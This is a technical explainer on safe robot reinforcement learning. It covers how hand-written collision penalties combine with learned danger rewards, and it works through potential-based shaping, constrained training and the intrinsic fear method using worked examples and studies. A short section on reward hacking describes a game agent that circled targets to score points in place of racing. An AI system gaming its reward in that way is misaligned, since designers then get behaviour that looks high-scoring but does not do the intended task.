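# Combining learned and hand-designed rewards for safe robot reinforcement learning

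## What a combined reward is and why one fixed penalty can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. For a robot, an engineer usually writes a short reward formula by hand, which adds a set number of points for reaching the goal and subtracts a set number for hitting something on the way. The robot can learn to push through obstacles if the collision penalty is too small, or to stay still if it is too large. One remedy is to keep the engineer's formula and add a second reward produced by a trained model. The sum of the two is a combined reward.

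### A robot that has to cross a room

A small wheeled robot must cross a furnished room to a dock on the far side. Its state is its situation at one moment, including its position, its speed and where the chairs are. An action is what it does next, such as sending a command to the wheels. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to an action, and training adjusts that rule. The return is the total reward over one attempt. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ a little below 1. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple example of a designed reward, with +10 for entering the goal square of a grid and −1 for entering any other square.

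Harm can go into the reward as a negative number, or it can have an account of its own. A cost is a signal that records harm and stays separate from the reward, for instance 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Constrained training then maximises return while keeping expected cost below a stated limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the most popular version as

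maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ,

where π is the policy, V_r its expected return, V_c its expected total cost and ξ the limit. With ξ = 0.01 and no discounting, the room-crossing robot may average one collision per hundred attempts. Stricter versions in the same survey demand that the limit hold with probability one, or at every single step. The average is less lax than it looks, though. The chance of at least one collision can never exceed the expected number of collisions, so a limit of 0.01 caps both.

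A combined reward does its work inside the reward:

r = r_designed + w · r_learned

Here r_designed is the reward a person writes, r_learned is the learned auxiliary reward, and w sets the weight of r_learned relative to r_designed. Many papers call r_designed the extrinsic reward and r_learned the intrinsic reward, terms from the psychology of motivation.

The word "learned" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to three different things. The first is a learned reward function, a model that takes in the state and action and outputs a number, which is what r_learned stands for above. The second is learned weights, where people write every term by hand and an algorithm sets only the coefficients. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) is of this kind. It composes a robot's task entirely from constraints, so the weights among the objectives are tuned automatically, but people still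 decide what each constraint measures. The third is a danger model, a network that predicts how likely harm is from the current state. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) is an example, with a cost that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and an upper limit on that cost. A danger model can also be used in a constraint or to veto an action, so it becomes a learned auxiliary reward only when someone adds its output to the reward sum.

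*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes adding a learned reward to a designed one from replacing the designed one, because most of the theory covers only addition. A designed reward that stays in the sum can still serve as a standard for evaluation, but if a learned reward replaces it, that standard has to come from somewhere else.

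### The arithmetic of a single penalty

Suppose the reward has no learned part yet. Reaching the dock adds 10, each step subtracts 0.1, and a collision subtracts c without ending the attempt. Future rewards are not discounted.

A trained robot has two ways across. The short route squeezes between the chairs in 20 steps, with a 10% chance of a collision. The long route goes round them in 40 steps, with a 0.5% chance. The expected returns are

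short: 10 − 2 − 0.10c = 8 − 0.10c
long: 10 − 4 − 0.005c = 6 − 0.005c

The long route scores higher when 0.095c > 2, or c is above about 21. With any smaller penalty, the risky route is optimal for the problem as written, and a better learning algorithm will only find it more reliably.

Now take a novice, a robot early in training that steers badly. On the long route it reaches the dock 30% of the time and collides 50% of the time. Say its run ends after 40 steps whether or not it has arrived. Its expected return is 3 − 4 − 0.5c, or −1 − 0.5c. A robot that never leaves its starting place sits there until a 60-step time limit and collects −6. Moving beats sitting only if c is below 10. (If failed runs also dragged on to the 60-step limit, the novice would average 54 steps and the ceiling would drop to 7.2.)

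So c has to be above 21 for one purpose and below 10 for the other. Three sample values show how this plays out:

| Penalty c | Trained, short route | Trained, long route | Novice, long route | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.975 | −3.5 | −6 |
| 15 | 6.5 | 5.925 | −8.5 | −6 |
| 25 | 5.5 | 5.875 | −13.5 | −6 |

The compromise penalty in the middle row fails at both jobs because the novice does better by staying put, and a robot that learned to drive anyway would take the risky route.

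A real learning algorithm gradually shifts the policy towards whatever has scored better lately, rather than comparing four numbers in a table. Lucky exploration can carry it past a stretch of low reward, but it still tends to move towards the behaviour the table favours, and experiments show this effect. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target near an obstacle, with collision penalties of 20, 100, 200 and 1,000 and 15,000 attempts at each setting. At 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. At 1,000, it collided less but stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets. The two middle settings earned comparable rewards, but the penalty of 200 produced half as many collisions as the penalty of 100. A workable fixed penalty therefore existed for that arm, but finding it meant trying several. The task is simple and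 the results are averaged over only three random seeds, but they fit the pattern expected from the room example.

More recently, *Trajectory First* (2025) also found that a large penalty can make a robot too timid. Under a sharply higher collision penalty in a button-pressing task, Domino, an existing method, learned policies that never touched the button and had returns near zero. The paper's own method, which begins by putting the policy in a high-reward region, still solved the task under the same penalty. This fits the arithmetic in the room example, where a large c is a problem for the novice robot but not the trained one, whose long route beats standing still for any penalty below 2,400.

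Whether a collision ends the attempt can affect what the robot learns. In Pham and colleagues' task it did, and at the lowest penalty, hitting the obstacle became a way to start afresh with little loss of reward. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar problem with a simulated arm moving among pillars. When collisions ended the attempt, preliminary training without the paper's extra safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The final version lets the arm pass through the pillars but gives it a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside one, on top of a constant step penalty. The room follows the same convention, so the robot can't escape later penalties by crashing early.

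### What a penalty says about acceptable risk

With a penalty of 25, the trained robot takes the long route. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check whether 25 is also a reasonable penalty for a collision, which is to find the collision rate at which driving and staying parked have the same return and ask whether anyone would accept that rate. A robot that always arrives in 40 steps and collides with probability p returns 6 − 25p, which equals −6 at p = 0.48. A robot that hits something on nearly half its crossings therefore gets about the same return as one left switched off. A designer who would rather park the robot than see more than one collision per hundred crossings needs a penalty of c = 1,200. The novice's expected return would then be −601.

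Knox and colleagues ran this check on published driving rewards. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven gave a higher return to a trip that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. None of the nine required safer driving than their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, though one came from a racing game, where safety hardly matters. All eight research groups that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. The room example shows how this could produce such lenient penalties, since anyone who lowers c until learning gets going will stop somewhere below the novice's ceiling. Knox and colleagues point out that whether a given collision weight discourages collisions or discourages driving depends on how good the current policy is. They suggest starting the weight low and raising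 it to its true value as the policy improves, which "Setting the balance between the two rewards" discusses.

The penalty's value is also hard to interpret. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a hand-set collision penalty is meaningful only relative to the size of the other reward terms. If the reward for docking in the room doubles, a penalty of 25 becomes half as large relative to it. The paper also notes that the simplest version gives the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

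Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Position*, that for some problems no coefficient gives the wanted answer. If the room also had a middle route of 31 steps with a 5.5% collision risk, that route would return 6.9 − 0.055c. It would beat the short route only when c is above 24.4 and the long one only when c is below 18, so no penalty would select it. Yet the middle route is the right choice if the rule is "at most 6% collisions" and the robot must commit to one route. Because a penalty sets an exchange rate between time and collisions rather than a level of safety, reaching a particular level takes repeated training. In one example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, hitting a target of 50% sparsity in a neural network took seven complete runs. Their evidence comes from small mathematical problems and classifiers rather than robots, and they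 concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit met in training may not hold on new data.

*ROSARL* (2023) argues for a better reward rather than a separate account of harm. It derives a penalty and proves that using it leads to behaviour that minimises the probability of visiting unsafe states. It also reports beating existing methods on continuous control tasks. These results are serious evidence that penalties can work, but they give less support to a penalty chosen in advance, because the algorithm estimates its penalty while the robot trains, and the paper warns that too large a penalty can slow learning.

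### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

If the trouble is that the novice gets too little encouragement, an obvious fix is to hand out small rewards for progress. One family of such rewards comes with a guarantee. Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and on each move from a state s to the next state s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the added rewards over an attempt are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum of the added rewards is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With discounting, the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so if the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

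*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding a potential-based reward does not change which policy is best. It also proved that, among added rewards that depend only on the transition, no other form is guaranteed to keep the best policy in every environment. Bahrpeyma explains that the potential can change during training, provided each step uses the old state's potential as it was when the robot left and the new state's potential as it was when the robot arrived.

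In the room, Φ could be −0.1 times the number of steps left to the dock. Each step in the right direction then earns 0.1 immediately, so the novice gets useful feedback long before it first arrives. The benefit comes entirely from the timing, since the difference between the novice's total return and the return from standing still is unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, this kind of shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with better guesses of each state's value.

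The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping cannot make the robot prefer a safer route if the best policy is unsafe. Suppose an engineer sets Φ to −5 among the chairs and 0 elsewhere to discourage the robot from taking the short route. The robot loses 5 on the way in and gets 5 back on the way out. At c = 5 the short route still scores higher, 7.5 to 5.975. Shaping can speed up learning, but in this case the robot will learn the unsafe policy sooner.

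A learned auxiliary reward without this restriction doesn't cancel out over an episode, so it can change which route is best. If a danger model subtracts 3 from the return for each pass between the chairs, the short route's return falls to 4.5 and the long route becomes better, even with the low penalty that lets the novice get started. This is the reason to include a learned part ("Learning a penalty from the robot's own accidents and contacts" covers how to obtain one). But the same freedom can also make a useless policy the best one. If the model instead adds 0.7 for every step spent well clear of furniture, standing still in an open corner returns 36, against about 34 for the long route.

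*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping terms that can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed, and none of the eight they examined closely discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the written or learned reward without doing what its designer wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which an agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It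 caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets were a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and they changed the best policy from racing to circling. A potential-based shaping reward would have given the boat nothing overall for a loop back to the same state. The boat's learning algorithm worked well, and Knox and colleagues object to the word "hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

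*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* later examined when such failures are impossible. It calls two rewards unhackable if a policy change that raises expected return on one can never lower it on the other. It shows that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Useful unhackable pairs exist if the set of possible policies is finite.

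## Choosing what to write by hand and what to learn

Two useful rewards usually conflict in some situations, so a designer who adds a learned term needs a way to check that a robot with a high total reward also behaves as intended. The score used for this check is worth defining before the reward. A sensible choice is safe success, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task without breaking any safety limit. A score that compares rewards in this way is an outer measure. The designer should keep it out of the sum the robot maximises, because that sum already mixes safety with everything else.

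Success rate or collision rate alone can mislead badly. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, a simulated arm had to reach past two pillars, which it could pass through at a small penalty. With the widest pillars, policies trained without the study's extra safety term collided in about 90% of attempts, yet nearly all of those attempts still reached the goal. Judged on success rate alone, these policies would have looked close to perfect. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, where a real arm had to lift a bar off a moving conveyor. One baseline collided in only two of ten trials, but it kept away from the crowded area and never removed a bar. Judged on collisions alone, it ties with a variant that removed the bar in seven of ten trials.

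Testing policies on conditions held back from training also helps. The pillar policies trained at a radius of 30 mm, where safe success was 94.3% with the extra term and 92.5% without it, a difference well within the noise. At the held-out radius of 55 mm, safe success was 89.4% with the term and 9.5% without it.

The task reward can have just a few terms. In the same study, a reward with only the distance to the goal, a penalty for each step and a collision penalty gave 95.3% safe success at the training radius. Removing the progress bonus from the full reward made little difference at any radius. Every extra term adds a weight to tune, so it seems fair to keep a term only if it improves the outer measure.

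### How far hand-written safety terms go

A formula may be enough for harms that a sensor or simulator can measure directly. In *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm picks small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm, so it can't avoid touching the person. Harm here means the force pressing into the hand, with a limit of 50 N.

Their reward has four hand-written terms. The reach term pays 500 for arriving at the object and otherwise subtracts the distance to the hand. The force term is zero until contact. The paper gives it as two cases, one below the limit and one above, but both reduce to the same line for a contact force F in newtons:

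r_force = 50 − F

A 10 N touch earns 40 and an 80 N blow loses 30. The third term discourages sudden changes between steps, and the fourth encourages long steps far from the hand and short ones close to it. (The published formula adds the third term with a plus sign although the text describes a penalty, so anyone reusing it should check the sign.)

| Weights: reach, force, jerk, proximity | Result in simulation |
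|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 52% of runs exceed 50 N |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 13% exceed 50 N, with completion time unchanged |
| 1, 2, 0, 0 | Over-cautious motion |
| 1, 2, 1, 0 | Steadier speed, but the arm can still approach too abruptly |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.2% exceed 50 N, with the fastest safe completion |

Doubling the force weight made the arm too cautious. The final version keeps the doubled weight but adds other terms to correct this, including one that encourages fast movement where speed does no harm. No variant combined a force weight of 1 with the jerk and proximity terms, so the doubling may not have been necessary.

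The final formula also tolerates harder contact than its results suggest. Ignoring the two smaller terms, a contact of force F earns 500 + 2(50 − F), or 600 − 2F, which stays positive up to 300 N. A 200 N blow to the hand therefore scores higher than never arriving. The arm learns to be gentle because it can find a gentle touch, which scores higher still. A designer can't count on that in a task where the gentle option is hard to find.

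Mulkana and colleagues also compared their reward with two constrained training methods in simulation. One of them, SAC-Lagrangian, had the same 0.2% violation rate but completed 55.6% of attempts against about 87% for ContactRL. The other, Constrained Policy Optimization, did worse on both counts, with 2.41% violations and 33.3% success. The tie at 0.2% doesn't say much about safety, since the paper counts a single violation for each method. (It also gives the total as 1,000 episodes, which would make the rate 0.1%.)

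On the physical robot, twelve people took part in 360 handovers, and the measured force stayed below 10 N throughout. That is a good result for the whole system, but it doesn't test the reward alone, because the researchers ran every handover with a smoothing filter and an energy limit between the policy and the motors. They added these safeguards because, in simulation, the learned policy couldn't guarantee safety once its actions were noisy. The energy limit is 0.30 J for a moving mass of 0.93 kg, which gives a top speed of about 0.8 m/s. Some participants also moved their hands a little to complete the pickup, and in a separate test only half of 30 reaches ended within 1 cm of the target.

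### Penalising closeness before contact

The ContactRL force term gives no signal before contact, which is fine when the task requires contact. If contact is the harm to avoid, a penalty that starts at the surface gives the robot no reason to keep its distance from the obstacle. The step penalty then favours the shortest path, which grazes the obstacle.

The extra term in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* starts 80 mm out. At a distance d from a pillar's surface it subtracts

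1.5 × ((80 − d) / 80)²

on every step, with d in millimetres. At 40 mm that costs 0.375 per step, and at the surface 1.5. Despite the name "potential field", this isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change the best path. Policies with the term kept 47.9 mm clear of the pillars on average, against 9.6 mm without it.

A bigger collision penalty was a poor substitute for the proximity term. Raising the penalty 25-fold left the clearance at 9.9 mm, and raising it 50-fold brought it to 17.3 mm. With the widest pillars, one of ten training runs reached at least 50% safe success at the 25-fold penalty and two of ten did at the 50-fold penalty, compared with all 30 runs that used the proximity term. The study did not test larger penalties.

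The margin made paths about 19% longer, and 5.7% of attempts at the training radius ended without reaching the goal. Doubling the proximity weight from 1.5 to 3 stopped three of ten runs from learning to reach the goal at all, so hand-written terms of this kind still need tuning. The simulation checked only the tip of the arm for collisions, and the pillars stood in nearly the same places every time.

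Haque and colleagues applied the idea to moving obstacles and a real arm. Their penalty grows roughly as 1/d once the arm is inside a safety margin, and a second term rewards adjustments that point away from the nearest surface. Removing both terms raised simulated collisions from 1% to 7% in the conveyor task and from 5% to 12% in a cube-pushing task. On the robot, the full method removed the bar in nine of ten trials, with one collision. Without the distance terms, there were six successes and three collisions. Ten trials are too few to measure the size of the benefit, though the direction matches the simulation. The full method also relied on a human demonstration and a map of safe positions, and it has no formal guarantee.

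### Whether a collision ends the attempt

In the pillar study's preliminary runs, a crash ended the attempt, and the policy without the proximity term always collided. The study doesn't explain why, but its final coefficients suggest a reason if they resemble the ones in those runs.

An arm that hasn't yet learned to get past the pillars might hover 0.4 m from its goal. It loses 0.4 in reward for distance and 0.05 for time at each step, or 45 over a full attempt of 100 steps, ignoring discounting. If a crash ended the attempt, hitting a pillar at step 10 would lose only 4.7, including the collision penalty of 0.2, so crashing would score far better than anything else the arm had learned to do. To prevent this with the collision penalty alone, the designer would have to raise it above 40, which is eight times the bonus for reaching the goal and likely to make the arm too cautious.

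Letting the attempt continue, as the final version does, avoids this problem, but the robot can then take a short cut through a pillar for little penalty. According to the study, this partly explains why the policies without the proximity term did so badly. A physical robot also often can't continue after a crash. Another option, not tested in these experiments, is to end the attempt but still apply the penalties for the remaining steps. The crash at step 10 then brings a total penalty of 45.2, slightly worse than hovering. Under any of these conventions, an attempt with a collision should count as a failure in the outer measure.

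### Learning the safety part or the task part

When a designer can't write a formula for every part of the reward, they have to decide whether to learn the task part or the safety part. The more obvious choice is to write the task reward by hand and add a learned safety signal, such as the output of a danger model. This suits a robot like the one crossing a room, because its goal is easy to write down but the warning signs of trouble are not.

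The reverse arrangement uses hand-written safety penalties and learns the reward for everything else. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) uses it to prepare a two-armed robot on wheels for household tasks. The first stage, called skill discovery, trains the robot in a rough simulator without a task. The robot receives a random code, and a network predicts the code from what happens next. The robot earns reward when the prediction is correct, so it learns a recognisably different behaviour for each code. Each component of the code belongs to one part of the scene, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, and the robot loses some reward if that component can also be predicted from other parts.

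To this learned reward the researchers add a safety reward with four penalties:

r_safe = −0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2·[collision] − 0.05·[excessive force]

Here, a is the current command to the robot, a_prev is the previous one, and each bracket equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The first penalty discourages large commands, and the second discourages sudden changes. The other two penalize collisions and excessive force on the robot. The weights were the same in every scene.

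Those weights look small beside the learned reward, which includes the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct code. If a component has four possible settings, a blind guess scores log(1/4), about −1.39, and a certain one scores 0. Making one component fully recognisable can therefore add about 1.39 per step, nearly seven times the collision penalty. A designer who borrows these weights for another robot should check whether bumping into furniture is the easiest way to make a behaviour recognisable, because the total reward would then favour bumping.

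In the second stage, the real robot learns a task by choosing among the codes, each of which triggers about five seconds of movement. A hand-written task reward, which again penalises collisions and large forces, replaces the skill-discovery reward. The learned reward therefore affects the real robot only through the set of movements it can choose from. Each method in the table had 50 minutes of practice on the robot per task. The table shows successes out of ten trials after training and the number of violations during training.

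| Task | SLAC | RLPD (also uses simulated data) | SERL (starts from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9 successes, 1 violation | 4 successes, 34 violations | 0 successes, 8 violations |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8 successes, 4 violations | 2 successes, 37 violations | 0 successes, 22 violations |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9 successes, 0 violations | 3 successes, 26 violations | 0 successes, 6 violations |
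| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7 successes, 0 violations | 0 successes, 33 violations | 0 successes, 9 violations |

These are some of the better real-robot results for any combination of learned and designed rewards. It is unclear how much of the safety comes from the four penalties, because Hu and colleagues tested versions without several other components, such as the separation between parts of the code and the long movements, but not a version without the safety reward. Practising with ready-made movements may be safer than sending raw commands, whatever the reward. Four of the five violations came in the obstacle task, where the obstacle was a bin. The simulated scene had no bin, so the robot had no chance to learn movements that avoid one.

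*Constrained Skill Discovery* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2024) earlier used a similar arrangement on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and its results show that the learned part of the reward also affects safety. Two existing skill-discovery rewards always gave more reward for covering more distance, so nearly every skill was a sprint, which is too aggressive for most hardware. The new version rewards the robot for matching a requested distance and direction, and it produced both slow and fast gaits. The real robot walked to two targets in succession and stopped accurately at each, with no task reward in training.

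The hand-written terms covered energy use, smoothness, posture, foot timing and unwanted contact. Atanassov and colleagues found that the robot learned diverse behaviour without these terms, which they say mostly made the motion smoother and better looking. They don't report how many safety violations occurred, so their work is evidence that learned skills can run on a real robot but only weak evidence about harm.

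When both arrangements are possible, there is a decent argument for writing the safety penalties by hand and learning the skill reward. If a learned danger signal is wrong in an unfamiliar place, the robot gets no warning and carries on towards its goal. A poor learned skill reward may leave the robot with useless skills, but the hand-written penalties still count each collision correctly (assuming their weights are large enough to matter). Neither SLAC nor the ANYmal work compared its method with a learned safety signal, so this argument remains untested.

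### Matching the choice to the harm

The choice depends first on whether anything can sense the harm. If so, a hand-written penalty is a sensible first attempt. The penalty needs this sensing only during training. The pillar study computed its penalty from the pillars' positions and size but gave the policy neither. That worked because the layout barely changed. A robot that meets new layouts also has to sense the obstacles during operation.

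How often the harm happens matters most when the safety signal is learned, because training it requires examples of the harm. SLAC's robot broke its safety constraints five times in 200 minutes of practice across the four tasks. That is an excellent safety record, but five examples are nearly useless for training a danger model. The RLPD baseline would have supplied 130 examples, but each one was a violation on real hardware.

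Simulating accidents can ease this shortage, and a rough simulator is enough when the harm depends mostly on geometry. Each SLAC scene, for example, took less than 20 minutes to build. Simulated forces are harder to trust. ContactRL's simulator modelled the hand as a flat plate weighing 0.5 kg, so the later readings from the real robot's wrist sensor are especially valuable. The missing bin also shows why designers should list the objects the robot will meet before relying on simulated collisions.

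People can easily notice some harms that sensors miss. A handover can stay under 10 N and still feel unpleasant. Mulkana and colleagues note that comfort also depends on how long the contact lasts and how large an area it covers, and they plan to ask participants about comfort. People's judgements of this kind can be used to train the missing part of the reward ("Learning the missing part from human preferences and demonstrations").

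A reward term is unsuitable for a harm that nobody can sense, simulate or recognise in time. A hard cap on speed or energy, like the one on the handover robot, at least limits the damage from accidents the designer never thought to describe.

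## Learning a penalty from the robot's own accidents and contacts

People can usually recognise an accident afterwards, even when they can't list the warning signs. Recognising accidents is enough to train a model that predicts danger. A designer can then subtract the model's output from the task reward, so the robot starts losing reward before a crash, not only when it happens.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, call this method intrinsic fear. They developed it for the deep Q-network (DQN), a learning program that estimates the return from each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A DQN trains on a store of past experience. As it gets better at avoiding crashes, crashes become a tiny share of that store, the network loses its low estimates for dangerous states, and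 the policy can drift back towards those states. A bigger collision penalty doesn't prevent this, because it has no effect on training once the store no longer contains crashes.

### Labelling the steps before a crash

Intrinsic fear gives the danger model its own memory, with one store for danger states and another for safe ones. Suppose the room-crossing robot hits a chair on its twelfth step, and the designer has chosen a fear radius of five steps. The states from steps 7 to 11 go into the danger store, and the earlier ones go into the safe store. A bump sensor can trigger this sorting, so nobody has to label the states by hand.

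After each action, the program updates the danger model on a batch drawn half from each store, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safe. The even split keeps crashes in the training data however rare they become, but it also inflates the scores, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. If one stored state in ten is a danger state, the even split multiplies the odds of danger by nine, and a state with a 10% chance of leading to a crash scores 0.5.

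The program then lowers the target that the DQN learns to predict:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the designed reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated return from s′. A discounted version multiplies the Q term by γ. F(s′) is the danger score, between 0 and 1, and λ is its weight. In the notation of a combined reward, the learned auxiliary reward is −F(s′) and its weight w is λ.

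The last step is to phase the penalty in. Lipton and colleagues increase λ linearly from zero to its full value over a set number of steps, because they found that this made training more stable when λ was large. An untrained danger model also gives arbitrary scores, so it makes sense to weight them lightly at first.

Two lines of the published pseudo-code are worth checking before copying it. The code applies the phased-in weight only when an attempt ends, although the text describes phasing in the penalty generally. It also subtracts the full penalty at the end of every attempt. That suits a game that ends when the player dies, but a robot's attempt also ends when it reaches the dock, so the code would penalize docking as if it were a crash.

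### What the guarantees cover

The penalty can change which policy is best, so Lipton and colleagues worked out how much this could reduce the designed reward. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the designed reward spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. If the danger model is accurate, the best policy for the combined reward earns an average designed reward within λε of the best possible.

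The proof takes three steps. The penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most λε. The new policy is the best one with the penalty included, so it scores at least as well as the original policy under that measure. Removing the penalty cannot lower the new policy's score.

With λ = 0.5 and 1% of the time in danger states, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The paper uses λ = 40 in one toy problem, where the bound is informative only if ε is below 2.5%, because no policy can lose more than 1 per step.

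This bound limits how much reward the robot can lose, but not how many accidents it has. It is tightest when the best policy without the penalty is rarely close to danger. Without a collision penalty, the room-crossing robot's best policy is the short route, which might spend a quarter of its steps close to furniture. The bound is then loose enough to let the robot switch to a slower route, as the designer wants. But for a task that requires contact, where the best policy is often close to danger, the bound gives little assurance that the robot will still do the job.

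A second theorem allows for mistakes in the danger model. In its simplest form, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to

λ(V + log(1/δ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of labelled states, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the model could fit. The constant in the proof is 3,200, so the guarantee can need a lot of data. With λ = 0.5 and a V of 1,000, N would have to exceed about 1.6 million before the bound fell below 1.

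The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet on a robot. This rate of improvement requires that some version of the model could classify every state correctly, but the same gap between two chairs sometimes leads to a crash and sometimes doesn't. The labelled states also have to resemble the ones the new policy visits, and a robot that has just discovered a new route can be relying on scores for places where the model has few examples ("Testing for the failures that remain" covers tests on unseen hazards). Lipton and colleagues add an error term in an appendix for the shift in visited states each time the policy changes.

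### Results from toy problems and Atari games

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem called Adventure Seeker to show how a DQN can forget what it learned. A player on a slope earns more per step the higher she stands but falls off if she goes past the top. The plain DQN learned to stop in time, but after more training it began always moving uphill. With intrinsic fear, using a radius of five steps and λ = 40, the player stopped falling within 14 attempts in every run. This is a good result in simulation, but even a few falls could be too many for an expensive robot.

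In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the radius made a big difference. With a short radius, some runs survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the danger score rose above zero only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. The better runs often had scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20. A robot's radius should cover at least the time it needs to brake or turn, but a very wide one will label much harmless driving as dangerous.

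Training the DQN on its crashes more often didn't improve on the plain version. The benefit therefore seems to come from penalising the approach to a crash, not just from training on the crash itself.

The Atari experiments counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used λ = 0.5. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear earned more points and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand attempts, while the version with intrinsic fear learned quickly. The most useful warning for robotics comes from Seaquest, a submarine game, where the score went up but the rate of lost lives stayed about the same, possibly because the policy accepted losing lives in order to score more points. Even with the penalty, a policy can still benefit from a crash if the extra reward is large enough. None of these experiments involved a physical robot.

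### How false alarms can favour the risky route

Take the room-crossing robot and set its hand-written collision penalty to zero. The short route then returns 8 and the long one 6. Each route has five steps near an obstacle, and the danger model scores them 0.5 each on the short route and 0.05 each on the long one. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the returns are

short: 8 − 5 × 0.5 = 5.5
long: 6 − 5 × 0.05 = 5.75

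The long route has the higher return. A fixed collision penalty had to be above 21 to achieve this and below 10 to get a novice moving, but a penalty based on the danger score can meet both conditions. With one danger state in ten, the novice's 50% chance of a collision gives a score of 0.9. Over five steps, the penalty adds up to 4.5 and brings the novice's return to −5.5, slightly better than the −6 for standing still. This works because the even split makes the score rise steeply at low risks, while the score's maximum of 1 limits the novice's penalty. However, only values of λ between about 0.9 and 1.1 satisfy both conditions.

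Now suppose the model also gives a false alarm of 0.05 on every step away from the obstacles. The short route has 15 such steps and the long one has 35:

short: 5.5 − 15 × 0.05 = 4.75
long: 5.75 − 35 × 0.05 = 4.0

The risky route again scores higher, because small errors in the penalty add up over a longer trip. A false penalty of 0.0125 per step is enough to make the two routes score equally.

Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. The long route becomes the better route again once λ passes 1.6, but at that point the novice gets a return of −11. It would do better by standing still, which gives −10.8 even if the false alarm also sounds at the starting place.

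An ordinary accuracy test that counts any score below 0.5 as "safe" would miss this error completely, because all of those false alarms score below 0.5. A better check is to add up the danger penalty along a few routes known to be safe and compare the total with the reward at stake. Here, the false alarms add a penalty of 1.75 to the long route, nearly as much as the 2 points it loses by being slower.

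### Choosing a threshold for the penalty

One remedy is to ignore danger scores below a threshold. The table applies two thresholds to the room, with the false alarms still present.

| Scores that count | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.75 | 4.0 | Short |
| Above 0.25 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Long |
| Above 0.60 | 8.0 | 6.0 | Short |

The lower threshold removes the false alarms and keeps the real warning. The higher one removes both.

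Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tested thresholds in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D world where stepping into the street ends the attempt without any explicit penalty. Before training the agent, they recorded 38 three-step approaches to the street and 38 harmless movements, and trained a danger model to tell them apart, so the model didn't learn from the agent's own accidents. An engineer could collect similar examples with a real robot by driving it towards a stairwell and stopping short, without having to record any falls.

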